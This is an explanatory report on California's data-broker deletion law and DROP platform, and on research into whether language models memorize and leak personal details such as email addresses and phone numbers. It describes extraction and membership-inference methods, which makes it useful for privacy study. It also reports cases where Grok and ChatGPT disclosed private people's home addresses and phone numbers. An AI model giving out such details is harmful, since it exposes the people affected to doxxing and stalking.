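She could go back to the shop, which would then normally have to notify the broker. But she would first have to identify the shop, which the FTC's study suggests is virtually impossible.

Even where the CCPA's duty applies, a company may claim that complying would take disproportionate effort. Under the CCPA's regulations, this depends on how the burden of responding compares with the likely effect on the consumer if the company does nothing. Emailing a dozen known buyers would hardly be disproportionate, especially since the CCPA already requires companies to have contracts with third parties that buy personal data from them. Finding everyone who copied a public web page might well be impossible, but the duty probably doesn't cover people who crawled the company's site, because the company didn't sell them the data.

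Brokers could partly solve this problem through their sales contracts, which must limit the purposes for which buyers use the data. A broker could add a clause requiring the buyer to delete a record when notified. But the Delete Act does not require such a clause, and CalPrivacy's objection to sharing requests with third parties could make it harder to notify buyers.

### What a broker may keep

The exemption that matters most for people-search sites is for publicly available information, which the CCPA excludes from its definition of personal information. This includes information lawfully made available from government records, and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the general public by the person or by widely distributed media.

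Joan's broker can keep her address and continue publishing it if the address came from the deed to her house, but it has to delete her phone number if the number came from a marketing list. After her request, her people-search page might still show her address without the phone number, and a crawler could copy the address again the next day.

Brokers may find it hard to tell which data is exempt. A broker that bought Joan's address from another broker may not know whether it came from a deed or a warranty card. Inferences can also draw on both exempt and non-exempt data. One commenter gave the example of a broker that combines exempt financial records with shopping history to label someone "wealthy and not healthy". CalPrivacy agreed that brokers must delete such inferences.

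The part about widely distributed media could also matter to AI developers. A developer that crawled Joan's page might argue that her address was public by the time it copied the page. This argument is somewhat circular, since a broker could then make private data public by posting it, and it should fail if the broker had no right to post the data. But the developer would hardly need this argument if the address came from a public deed.

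The CCPA's general list of exemptions also lets a broker keep data that it reasonably needs to complete a transaction, protect security, fix errors or comply with the law. Further exemptions cover data that other privacy laws regulate, such as credit reports and medical records. A broker that keeps personal information under one of these exemptions may use it only for the exempt purpose. If it keeps Joan's phone number to detect fraud, it can't use the number to train a marketing model, though it might be able to train a fraud-detection model on it.

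### The First Amendment dispute

Some critics argue that deletion laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Their best-known precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. The majority reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech, and that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others, such as researchers, use the same records.

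Critics of the DROP rules raised similar arguments with CalPrivacy. They claimed that selling and disclosing consumers' information is protected expression, that the rules regulate it by content, and that privacy is not a substantial enough interest to justify that regulation. Some warned that people who delete their data might miss news they would want, such as scholarships or discounts. Others objected even to standardizing names and dates, arguing that it forces brokers to alter their databases.

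The objection to standardizing is weak because, as CalPrivacy pointed out, a broker can standardize a temporary copy of its identifiers and leave the originals alone. On the broader question, the agency replied more briefly that the state has a substantial interest in privacy and that the rules govern how companies handle data after a verified request. A more sympathetic commenter suggested another defense, that brokers pose an unusual risk because people don't know about them and never consented.

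Defenders of the Delete Act also have a fairly good reply to *Sorrell* itself. Vermont's law depended on what the buyer wanted to do with the records, while the Delete Act applies to most sales regardless of purpose, and only when the person asks. A federal appeals court upheld the national Do Not Call registry in 2004 partly because each household decides whether to join. But that registry stops companies from calling people who don't want to listen, whereas the Delete Act stops a broker from telling a willing buyer about Joan, and courts have generally been more protective of speech to a willing audience.

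The exemption for public information makes the Delete Act easier to defend, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly protected the publication of truthful information from public records. But it also lets brokers keep Joan's home address, which is what a stalker would most want. New Jersey's Daniel's Law is stricter but covers fewer people. It lets judges, police officers and some others demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses. A federal judge rejected a First Amendment challenge to that law in 2024, and the companies appealed.

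The CCPA also exempts data that a business needs to exercise free speech. This exemption presumably applies narrowly, to activities such as journalism, because if selling data always counted as speech, any broker could refuse any deletion request.

### Fines and audits

A broker that fails to process requests on time may owe $200 per consumer per day, according to *Processing DROP requests*, CalPrivacy's guide for brokers. Ignoring only Joan's request for a month would cost it about $6,000. White reports that people had submitted 450,000 requests by early August, in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A broker that held data on all of them and deleted none of it could theoretically owe up to $90 million a day. CalPrivacy rejected calls for a grace period in which brokers could correct violations, but it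 says it will consider the circumstances of each case.

From January 1, 2028, brokers must also undergo an independent audit every three years. Under CalPrivacy's August draft, the first audit for existing brokers would cover the two years from August 2026, with a report due by November 1, 2028. Auditors would have to test each step, from the choice of lists to the use of the suppression list, and could not rely mainly on assurances from the broker's managers. They would also check whether the broker had passed deletion requests on to its service providers, but the draft does not require them to find out who bought the data.

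The public may not learn much from the audit reports. A broker must keep its report for six years but has to submit it only if CalPrivacy asks, and the statute does not require anyone to publish it. The details of the audit rules may also change, since CalPrivacy formally proposed them on November 13 and will hold a public hearing on January 6, 2027, according to its *Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations* (2026).

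### Outside California

Vermont, Texas and Oregon set up their broker registries without a deletion platform like DROP. Many states have general privacy laws with a right to deletion, and some of these rights cover more data than the CCPA's. Virginia's, for example, covers data that a company obtained about a person from someone else. The company can delete such data or stop processing it for all but exempt purposes, which in theory should keep it out of future training. But a Virginian has to find each broker and send it a separate request.

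A federal bill also called the DELETE Act would have required the FTC to run a national deletion system for data brokers. Its sponsors introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither version passed.

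## Do data brokers delete when asked?

Most brokers say they delete data when asked. Those that publish figures claim to fulfil over 80% of deletion requests, and since August 2026 they have reported an average of more than 200 deletions for each person who uses DROP. These claims are hard to check. Researchers who wrote to hundreds of brokers before DROP began could not look inside the brokers' databases and usually never learned the outcome. People-search sites are easier to check because anyone can see whether a page is still up, and removal from those sites has been inconsistent.

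### Requests from people who don't exist

In late 2025, van Kempen and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, tried to send a deletion request and an opt-out request to every broker on California's registry. They invented one person to request deletion and another to opt out, and searched for both names to check that they didn't belong to anyone real. They didn't use their own names because a broker could have looked them up and guessed that the requests were part of a study.

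The registry listed 535 brokers at the time, but the team could send only 322 deletion requests. Of the others, 85 wanted details that the team could not or would not invent, such as a Social Security number. A real person could have supplied that number, but only by giving a data broker more sensitive information. Another 45 gave no contact information or no way to request deletion, and 33 had faulty forms. Most of the rest were duplicate entries or had dead websites.

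Only 97 of the 322 brokers told Patrick the outcome of his request, half of them within three days. The other 70% never did, although the CCPA's regulations require a business to tell the person whether it has complied. Some brokers may have thought the message shown after he submitted their form was enough. It might be, if the broker deletes the data immediately, but the person often can't tell from the message whether the broker has deleted anything or only received the form.

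About 2.5% of the brokers, or roughly eight, replied that they had deleted Patrick's data, though there was none to delete. These replies could be honest if the brokers had saved his name and email address from the request itself and then erased them. But some brokers may send everyone the same confirmation, in which case a real person who receives it can't tell whether any data was deleted.

The invented identities also limit what the study can show. The correct reply to Patrick was that the broker had found nothing, and a broker could send that reply whether or not it had searched. It could also have decided that the request was fake and ignored it. To learn whether brokers erase real data, a researcher needs someone the broker has on file. That person would ask to see what the broker holds about them, which is called an access request, then request deletion, and then send a second access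 request to see what was left. The team considered recruiting volunteers, but staff of the university's ethics board led them to believe that approval would be nearly impossible.

The study also tested a weaker deletion right than the one Californians now have. Patrick's requests relied on the CCPA, which might have required a broker that had bought all its data to answer a real Patrick but not to delete his data. DROP requests rely on the broader Delete Act, so the 30% response rate is weak evidence of how brokers treat them.

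Annamaria's opt-outs reached 358 brokers. A broker may ask for enough information to find a person's record, but it is not allowed to require proof of identity, because opting out is meant to be easy. Yet 22% of the brokers required identity checks, and another 39% asked for more details than they seemed to need. Of the 66 brokers that replied that they had no data on her, only 11 said they had put her on an opt-out list. This could matter a lot for a real person, since a broker that keeps no note of her request might later buy her record and sell it.

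After receiving the requests, three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people, which the CCPA forbids. Another broker confirmed a deletion and enclosed a sample of its consumer records, which included information about real people.

An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Consumer Beware*, used a real person. One of the researchers sent access requests to 454 brokers in late 2024, according to a summary in van Kempen and colleagues' newer paper. More than 40% never replied, and very few reported having any data about the researcher. That is surprising because the industry's larger companies claim to cover nearly every American adult. However, many brokers deal only in devices or business contacts, and others may have failed to match the request to their records. Some may also have given a false answer, which an access request can't reveal.

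People-search sites seem to answer more often. Van Kempen and colleagues cite work by Take and others, who sent access and deletion requests to 20 such sites and got response rates between 82% and 100%. The procedure varied depending on who was asking, even at a single site.

### Request forms and published statistics

Gueorguieva and colleagues at Stanford checked whether data brokers published the statistics that the Delete Act requires, and whether brokers' websites let people exercise their rights. They did not send test requests to see what brokers would delete.

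The law gave brokers until July 1, 2025 to publish how many requests of each type they had received in 2024. When the team checked 45 days later, 9% of the 522 registered brokers had published everything and 45% had published nothing. The 9% excludes any broker that left out even one of the five types of request. For deletion requests alone, 53% of brokers gave a number. A broker that doesn't publish its numbers may still delete data promptly, but nobody outside the company can check.

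The team examined the websites of a sample of 250 brokers and weighted the results to represent all 522. Most brokers (88%) offered a way to request deletion, but 43% did not let people exercise all six of their rights under the CCPA. The gaps were mostly in less popular rights, such as the right to correct one's data.

The team found that 64% of brokers had at least one feature that made requests harder. The most common was a separate form for each right, even when every form asked for the same details. One opt-out required solving eight CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to prove that the user is human) in a row, including math equations. A company that one researcher had never heard of emailed them to verify their name, without mentioning which broker or request this concerned. A cautious person would probably have deleted the email as spam, which might have stopped the request.

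Forbidden identity checks are a common violation by either Stanford's figure (37%) or UC Irvine's (22%). The two figures are not quite comparable, because Stanford also counted checks on requests to limit the use of sensitive data, while UC Irvine put brokers that merely asked for too many details in a separate group.

Brokers that publish statistics report fulfilling more than 80% of requests of every type except requests to know what data a broker holds, for which the rate is 73%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the lack of response to Patrick, though a broker can delete data without telling anyone. They also cover only about half of the industry, probably the better-organized half, since brokers that publish are more likely to be subsidiaries of larger companies, which may have staff to handle requests. About 15% of brokers gave totals without saying how many requests they had fulfilled,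 and 7% gave totals that did not equal the requests they had fulfilled plus those they had denied.

The median broker with published figures received 3,268 requests in 2024, while the busiest received 29.6 million. Among brokers with few requests, 55% failed to offer every right, compared with 18% of those with many. It isn't clear which is the cause. Brokers that receive few requests may not bother to build a proper form, but the lack of one would also keep requests low.

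Some brokers made their deletion forms hard to find. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), a newsletter guide to DROP, says that reporters at two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and CalMatters, found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept them out of Google's search results. People could still reach these pages through a link on the broker's website, but not by searching Google for the broker's name and "delete my data". Much of the code has since disappeared, according to The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026).

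DROP spares Californians these forms, but people in other states still have to use them. The UC Irvine computer science undergraduate who sent Patrick's 322 deletion requests needed about 25 hours, or a little under five minutes each, and most people would take longer.

### Paid removal services

Someone without 25 hours to spare can pay a company such as DeleteMe, Incogni or Optery to send the requests. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) examined ten of these services, which remove personally identifiable information (PII). According to van Kempen and colleagues' summary, the services varied greatly in which brokers they covered, and none was fully effective.

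In part of the study, volunteers subscribed to four of the services and checked the records each one found. The services got just under half of these records removed. The volunteers judged that only about two in five of the records were about them. If Joan Tarrow hired such a service, it might spend much of its effort on other women with her name while her own page stayed up.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, ran a simpler test in 2024. It searched 13 people-search sites for volunteers' listings, signed 28 of the volunteers up with removal services, and checked the sites again over the next four months. By the end, 117 of these volunteers' 332 listings, or 35%, were gone. Staff sent opt-out requests by hand for a few other volunteers, and about 70% of those listings disappeared. This suggests that many people-search sites remove a listing when they get a proper request,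 and that the removal services are responsible for some of the failures.

These tests come closer than the others to showing what happens to real people's data, because the volunteers were real and the researchers could look for their pages. A missing page doesn't prove deletion, though, since a broker can take down the page and keep the database record. For AI training, the page matters more than the record, at least when a crawler collects the data. But crawlers visit many sites, so if Joan's address is on ten of them and she gets it removed from seven, the next crawl could still pick it up from the other three.

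### What brokers have reported through DROP

Under DROP, a broker must report a status for every request it receives, which changes what outsiders can learn. The number of users doubled to 600,000 between early June and late November 2026, but that is still only about 1.5% of California's population.

| Date in 2026 | People signed up | Outcomes that brokers had reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Over 300,000 | None, since processing had not begun |
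| Early October | Over 550,000 | 99% of users had a deletion from at least one broker, and 70% from 100 or more |
| October 12 | No new figure | 99.9% had a deletion from at least one broker, and a typical user from more than 150 |
| November 24 | Over 600,000 | More than 200 deletions per user, on average |

The June figure comes from CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), and the early October figures come from the agency's DROP questions and answers. Tobin (2026) quotes the October 12 announcement in *The Fine Print*, a series on the blog of the privacy-app company Sirveil. Smalley (2026) reports the latest numbers in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*.

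The 99.9% figure is less impressive than it looks, because one broker with a file on nearly every adult in the state could produce it alone by deleting the data of every user it found. The average of 200 deletions per user is more informative. DROP sends requests to over 650 brokers, so on average about a third of them have reported deleting something about each user. The rest reported one of the other statuses or had not finished. The published totals don't separate these cases, and Tobin urges CalPrivacy to break them down.

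Tobin's main objection is that the brokers count the deletions themselves. The October announcement described nearly 100 million consumer profiles as "reported deleted", and CalPrivacy's totals depend on brokers choosing the right status.

Even so, the totals probably reflect many real matches. A broker that wanted to avoid the work could report "Record not found" as easily as "Record deleted", and would attract less attention, because a broker that reports a deletion admits it had the person on file. False reports are therefore more likely to be among the "Record not found" reports, which the published figures don't include.

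There is still no independent evidence on whether brokers comply with DROP requests. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked DROP users to help its reporters test this. In mid-November, van Kempen and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how effective DROP was, partly because brokers may take up to 90 days to collect and carry out a request. They suggest assessing it six to twelve months after August 2026. Researchers can't use Patrick to test DROP, because it checks that each user lives in California. They would need residents willing to send access requests before and after using DROP.

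According to the law firm Manatt's guide, *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), CalPrivacy said at recent board meetings that it would review brokers' activity and outcomes from the first 90 days. That period ended in late October. The board met on November 5 and 6, but CalPrivacy's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) lists no item on DROP's results. The independent audits that the Delete Act requires don't begin until 2028.

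### Fines so far

CalPrivacy has punished data brokers mainly for failing to register. Its press release *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (November 17, 2026) reports 17 actions against data brokers as part of a sweep against unregistered ones. An unregistered broker receives no DROP requests, so getting it to register may do more for deletion than the size of the fine suggests.

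The fines are small. Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live*, another law firm's guide, describes two from last winter. ROR Partners, a marketing firm that had used billions of data points to build consumer profiles, paid $56,600. S&P Global, a financial-data company with billions of dollars in annual revenue, paid $62,600 after an administrative error left it off the registry. S&P's fine equals 313 days at the statutory rate of $200 a day.

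Two cases from August 2026 concern people's requests more directly. LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, settled claims that it had not registered and had required people to give unnecessary information to opt out, as Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports. This was the agency's first case against a broker under both the CCPA and the Delete Act, and it involved much the same practice the two university teams had found to be widespread. SalesIntel, a Virginia broker, agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and to honor DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

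None of these fines was for ignoring a DROP request. The latest decision against a broker in CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* is dated August 27, before the end of the 45 days that brokers had from August 1 to process their first batch. Ignoring requests could cost a broker far more than failing to register, because the penalties for ignored requests add up with each person affected.

Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* mentions a letter in which the industry asked CalPrivacy to limit enforcement during DROP's first year. It also reports that lawmakers have passed a bill that would shorten the 45-day cycle to 30 days, leaving brokers less time to comply.

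### What happens at the buyers

None of these audits followed a person's data from a broker to its buyers. UC Irvine recorded brokers' replies, Stanford examined their websites, and the tests of removal services looked at brokers' own pages. DROP's statuses also cover only the broker's own copy. If Joan sees "Record deleted", the broker has reported deleting its copy, but she can't tell whether the buyers deleted theirs.

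There is little reason to expect those copies to disappear, since the Delete Act doesn't require brokers to tell buyers about a deletion request. Whether they do may depend on how the buyer gets its data. Suppose an insurer receives a new file from the broker every month and overwrites the old one. Joan would drop out of its records with the next file, even though nobody told the insurer to delete her. A company that bought the file once, perhaps to train a model, would still have her data, as would an insurer that kept its old files.

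Researchers could test this by planting data that they would recognize wherever it turned up. Some earlier studies of apps and websites entered invented people's details for companies to collect. Van Kempen and colleagues note that this would be very complicated with brokers, which don't deal with consumers directly. A volunteer might instead give a new email address to a single shop that sells its customer list and wait for marketing from companies that could only have got the address through a broker. The volunteer would then use DROP and see whether the emails stopped.

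Such a test would work only for buyers that contact people. An AI developer that bought the same list would have no reason to email anyone on it, so the volunteer's inbox would look the same whether or not the address was in a training corpus. A researcher would have to check the corpus, which most large developers keep private.

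## Does a trained model keep the personal details it saw?

Large models keep some of the personal details in their training data, mostly the ones that appeared many times. In one recent experiment, researchers got language models to produce about a quarter of the email addresses that had appeared 50 times or more in the training data, but only one in 600 of those that had appeared once. A model probably can't reproduce an address that was on a single crawled page, but the risk is much higher if dozens of people-search pages carried it. It is hard for people to find out whether a model can reproduce their address, because a model that leaves it out of one answer may give it in another, and the statistical tests for whether a record was in the training data barely work on records that appeared only once.

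### What counts as memorization

Memorization means that a model retains specific training content and can reproduce it. In the usual test, a researcher gives the model the first part of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues with exactly the words that came next. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), this is the standard measure in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models. Typically, the prompt is 50 tokens long and the next 50 must match. The model picks the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer every time.

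This test can miss text that a model has memorized. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, but ranked the correct 37th token second. Because the test always takes the top-ranked token, the model produced a wrong token at that point and the test missed the passage. Chatbots, however, normally choose among the probable tokens partly at random. With that method, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

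Hayes and colleagues therefore measure how likely a model is to produce the text, which anyone with access to its token probabilities can calculate without generating thousands of answers. Suppose someone asks a model for Joan's phone number. It gives a probability of 0.5 to "559" (Fresno's area code), then 0.1 to "555", then 0.02 to "0142". Multiplying these gives the probability that one answer contains her full number, which is 0.001. If *q* stands for that probability, the chance that her number appears at least once in *n* answers is:

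1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 0.001, a single answer will leave out Joan's number 99.9% of the time, but the chance that the number appears at least once in 1,000 answers is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. One answer without the number is therefore very weak evidence that the model hasn't kept it. Ten such answers aren't conclusive either, since they would occur about 6% of the time even if the model included her number in one answer out of four.

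A one-in-a-thousand chance of giving Joan's phone number would be strong evidence that the model had memorized it, because a model that had learned only that Fresno numbers start with 559 would get her other seven digits right less than once in a million tries. But a stranger who collected 1,000 answers might have hundreds of different numbers and no idea which was hers. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check such details by other means, so a leak can do harm even if it takes many attempts.

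The formula assumes the same wording and settings each time, and a different question may have a very different *q*. A refusal is even less informative than a clean answer, because developers can train a model to decline a question without removing what it memorized.

### Planted biographies

To find out what causes memorization, researchers need to control how often a model sees a record. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this by generating short biographies of invented people and planting them in a crawled corpus. Each biography had nine details, such as a birthplace, university, date of birth and email address. The team randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on the corpus. They also trained matching models without any planted text.

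Random assignment matters because repeated text on the web is often unusual in other ways. For example, a model may reproduce a famous quotation because it appeared thousands of times or because its wording is easy to predict. In Hubble, the biographies that appeared 16 times were no more predictable on average than those that appeared once, so the difference in memorization must come from the repetition.

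In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for near-perfect results when the researchers supplied most of it and tested for one missing detail. Results were much worse when they supplied only the name. An ex-partner who knows Joan's birthday, hometown and old university would therefore have a better chance of getting her email address than a stranger who knows only her name. The model also retained some kinds of detail better than others, so it could reproduce one fact from a biography and fail to reproduce another.

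Three other factors affected how much the models kept:

- **Corpus size.** The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.
- **Model size.** The larger models memorized biographies after fewer copies.
- **Timing.** When planted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than if the copies had been spread throughout.

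The effect of timing makes sense because training keeps adjusting the same weights, so later text can gradually overwrite what the model learned from earlier text. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers put sensitive data early in training. That could help with a dataset they know to be sensitive, but it is less useful for personal details scattered across a web crawl, because a developer that could find them all could remove them instead.

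It is hard to say how many copies of a biography a leading model would need to see to memorize it. If only the share of the corpus mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would equal 960 copies in Olmo 3's 6 trillion. But leading models have far more weights than Hubble's, which lowers the number needed. Wei and colleagues tested only a fivefold increase in corpus size, so 960 is at most a rough illustration.

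### Why many people-search sites are worse than one

Developers routinely remove duplicate text from their training data, which should protect Joan if a crawler copied the same page 20 times. It protects her much less if 20 people-search sites each format her details differently. One might have "Joan Tarrow lives at 418 Alder Court", while another lists "Tarrow, Joan, age 58" above a table of addresses. A program that looks for identical passages would keep both.

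Another experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that these differences in wording don't prevent memorization. They trained models on reworded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. When trained on many versions, the 8-billion-weight model was better at supplying the details from a name alone than the model that had seen exact copies. The reworded text seems to have taught it the facts about each person, not just a fixed string of words.

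The team did not test people-search pages, but they resemble the reworded biographies because brokers copy from each other and publish the same facts in different formats. Removing a page before the next crawl therefore helps somewhat, even if other sites still list the address, as future training data will contain fewer copies of it.

### Real email addresses and phone numbers

Researchers have recovered real people's details from language models. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, according to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026). Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023. These experiments showed that extraction was possible, but not how likely it was for a typical person in the training data.

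In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models whose training corpus included about half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. From these emails they compiled 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that the models had seen in training. They generated 315,000 pieces of text with the models and checked which of these details appeared. The models produced 1,843 of the email addresses (2.1%) and 1,091 of the phone numbers (4.0%).

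| Times the detail appeared in training | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The first few copies of a personal detail in the training data make almost no difference to how often a model reproduces it, but the rate climbs steeply after about a dozen. The most exposed people probably had their details in an email signature, which every message and quoted reply repeated. Larger models also reproduced more. Among four models that differed only in size, the number of real addresses in 5,000 outputs rose from 6 to 263 as the models grew from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights.

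These percentages don't apply directly to current chatbots. The largest of the seven models has 6 billion weights, and none has the safety training that leads a commercial assistant to decline such requests. The table also combines results from every model and prompt, so no single model leaked this much. The percentages could also understate leakage, because the team counted only Enron details and excluded real addresses from elsewhere in the corpus.

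Luo, Chen and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) that much of what looks like memorization is good guessing. If a prompt contains the name Joan Tarrow and the model answers joantarrow@gmail.com, it could have produced the address without ever having seen it, because the name was in the prompt and gmail.com is an extremely common ending.

To allow for this, they measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt. They tested three models, the largest with 13 billion weights, in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded a detail in the training data, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. But most of these successes came when the prompt already contained nearly the whole answer, for instance a fax number one or two digits different from the phone number.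 When less than half of the answer appeared in the prompt, the success rate was close to zero. The models could even complete addresses that weren't in the training data if the prompt contained enough clues.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the privacy risk. This is a fair criticism of studies that treat every correct email address as memorized, but it doesn't explain all of Makhlouf and colleagues' results. Some of their prompts contained no names or other personal details. They acknowledge that a model could still have guessed some addresses by combining a common name with "@enron.com", but it could hardly have guessed a ten-digit phone number that way.

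The two studies are easier to reconcile if repetition is the main cause of leakage. In the Enron data, the 20% of addresses that appeared 14 times or more made up 83% of those recovered. Luo and colleagues drew their examples from ordinary web pages, where most people's contact details probably appear only a few times. Makhlouf and colleagues also found very little leakage when details appeared that rarely.

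Neither study tested home addresses. They are probably more like phone numbers than email addresses, since nothing about the name Joan Tarrow suggests 418 Alder Court. A model that produced her address without looking it up would almost certainly have memorized it.

### Facts about people who are not famous

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested what models had learned about 200 real people, half of them well known online and half much less so. The test covered each person's occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Staufer worded each fact in 11 ways and measured whether a model assigned the true version a higher probability than 100 false ones.

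A model might infer the right answer from the person's name alone, for example that someone called Giovanni Rossi speaks Italian. To correct for this, Staufer calculated how much more probable an answer became when the sentence named the person instead of beginning with "This person", then subtracted the average increase for scrambled or similar-looking names. If "nurse" became more probable after "Joan Tarrow" but not after "Jaon Tarrwo", the model had probably learned something about Joan in particular.

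Under a strict definition, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. The true answer had to rank first for every phrasing of the question. When one phrasing was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. The lenient definition may matter more to someone worried about exposure, since a stranger needs only one phrasing that works.

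Some models had learned much less. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion weights, showed no consistent knowledge of 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, possibly because its developer filtered the training data more heavily. Larger models had not always learned more facts than smaller ones in the same family, but they tended to give correct answers with greater confidence.

Even the lesser-known people in this study had entries in Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia. Joan presumably doesn't have one, and her occupation is far less sensitive than her address. The results show that a model can learn about people who are not famous, but probably overstate what it has learned about someone who appears only on people-search sites.

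Staufer also found that adding other true facts to the prompt made models less likely to favor the right answer, whereas in Hubble extra details helped a lot. This may be because the Hubble prompts repeated the exact text that the model had trained on. Staufer's facts came from a database and may never have appeared together in that form in the training data.

### Memory, inference, invention and search

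Besides repeating details that it memorized or looked up, a chatbot can infer them or make them up.

Models can infer a lot about people without having seen their records. In a 2023 study that Staufer cites, large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. If Joan mentions the summer heat, a local high school and her coming retirement, a model might work out that she is in her fifties or sixties and lives in Fresno, but it would not work out her house number. Deleting her broker records would do little to prevent such inferences, because the model relies on what she wrote and on general knowledge about other people.

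A model can also combine memorization with inference. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs under invented usernames in a model's training text, then gave the model a description of one user and had it choose the matching username from ten. The description had never appeared in the training text, but in the best case the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Models that don't search the web very often invent personal details. In one of Makhlouf and colleagues' tests, a model produced an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run, of which only 27 matched the training data. Most of the others were probably fictional, though a few may have belonged to people outside the Enron emails. An invented phone number can be a nuisance to someone who happens to have that number.

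A chatbot can also give out a real person's phone number as someone else's. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that the two chatbots gave a Spanish engineer's number as the contact for pharmacies and shops. He received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months. His number may have been in the training data or on a web page that the chatbots misread, and his callers could not tell which.

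Live search probably explains many of the most alarming cases. Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025) describes entering the names of 33 people who were not public figures into Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Ten queries returned the person's current home address, seven an old one, and four a work address. About a dozen answers gave details of other people, often with similar names. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

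Dupré suggests that Grok was searching online databases of personal information and cross-checking them against social media and other sites. The results fit that explanation better than memorization, because Grok often returned lists of people with similar names, along with their relatives and past addresses, much as a people-search site does. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, treats the episode as a data broker problem and urges chatbot companies not to make it easier to expose people this way.

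In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave him a phone number and address he had not used for years, apparently from an online PDF of a records request he sent to the FTC in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak. Gemini refused to give out his number. But when he typed in a number he shares freely and asked whose it was, Gemini correctly named him, so its refusal did not mean it lacked the information.

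An assistant with access to search can also combine details that were harmless when they were separate. A person may have put a hobby on one site and an employer on another without expecting anyone to connect them. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes AI agents that build systematic profiles from publicly available data.

Users can often tell when an assistant has searched, because it links to the pages it used. If the assistant repeatedly gives Joan's address with search turned off, the model has probably memorized it.

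### Proving that a record was used

Joan may want to prove that a developer trained a model on her record, even if the model never outputs it. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training corpus. Most versions use the model's average error on a text, which training reduces. A model tends to have a lower error on text it trained on than on similar text outside the corpus, so an unusually low error on Joan's record would suggest that the record was in the corpus.

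A low error can also mean that the text is easy to predict, so the test needs a comparison. Some methods compare Joan's record with slightly altered versions. More powerful ones train many models, some with the record and some without, to see how much difference the record makes.

Researchers usually score these methods by the probability that a method ranks a random record from the corpus above a random record from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Wei and colleagues tested four methods on the biographies, using their model with 8 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens.

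| Copies of the biography in the corpus | Best score among the four methods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.686 |
| 16 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

The test is therefore nearly useless for a record that appeared once and extremely good for one that appeared 64 times. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on web pages containing email addresses and got scores between 0.50 and 0.60. More computing power helps only up to a point. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) used one of the strongest methods, which requires training many comparison models, and still scored below 0.7 in practical settings, with models of at most 1 billion weights. Joan could not afford to do the same for a leading model, and she would also need a sample of the developer's training data.

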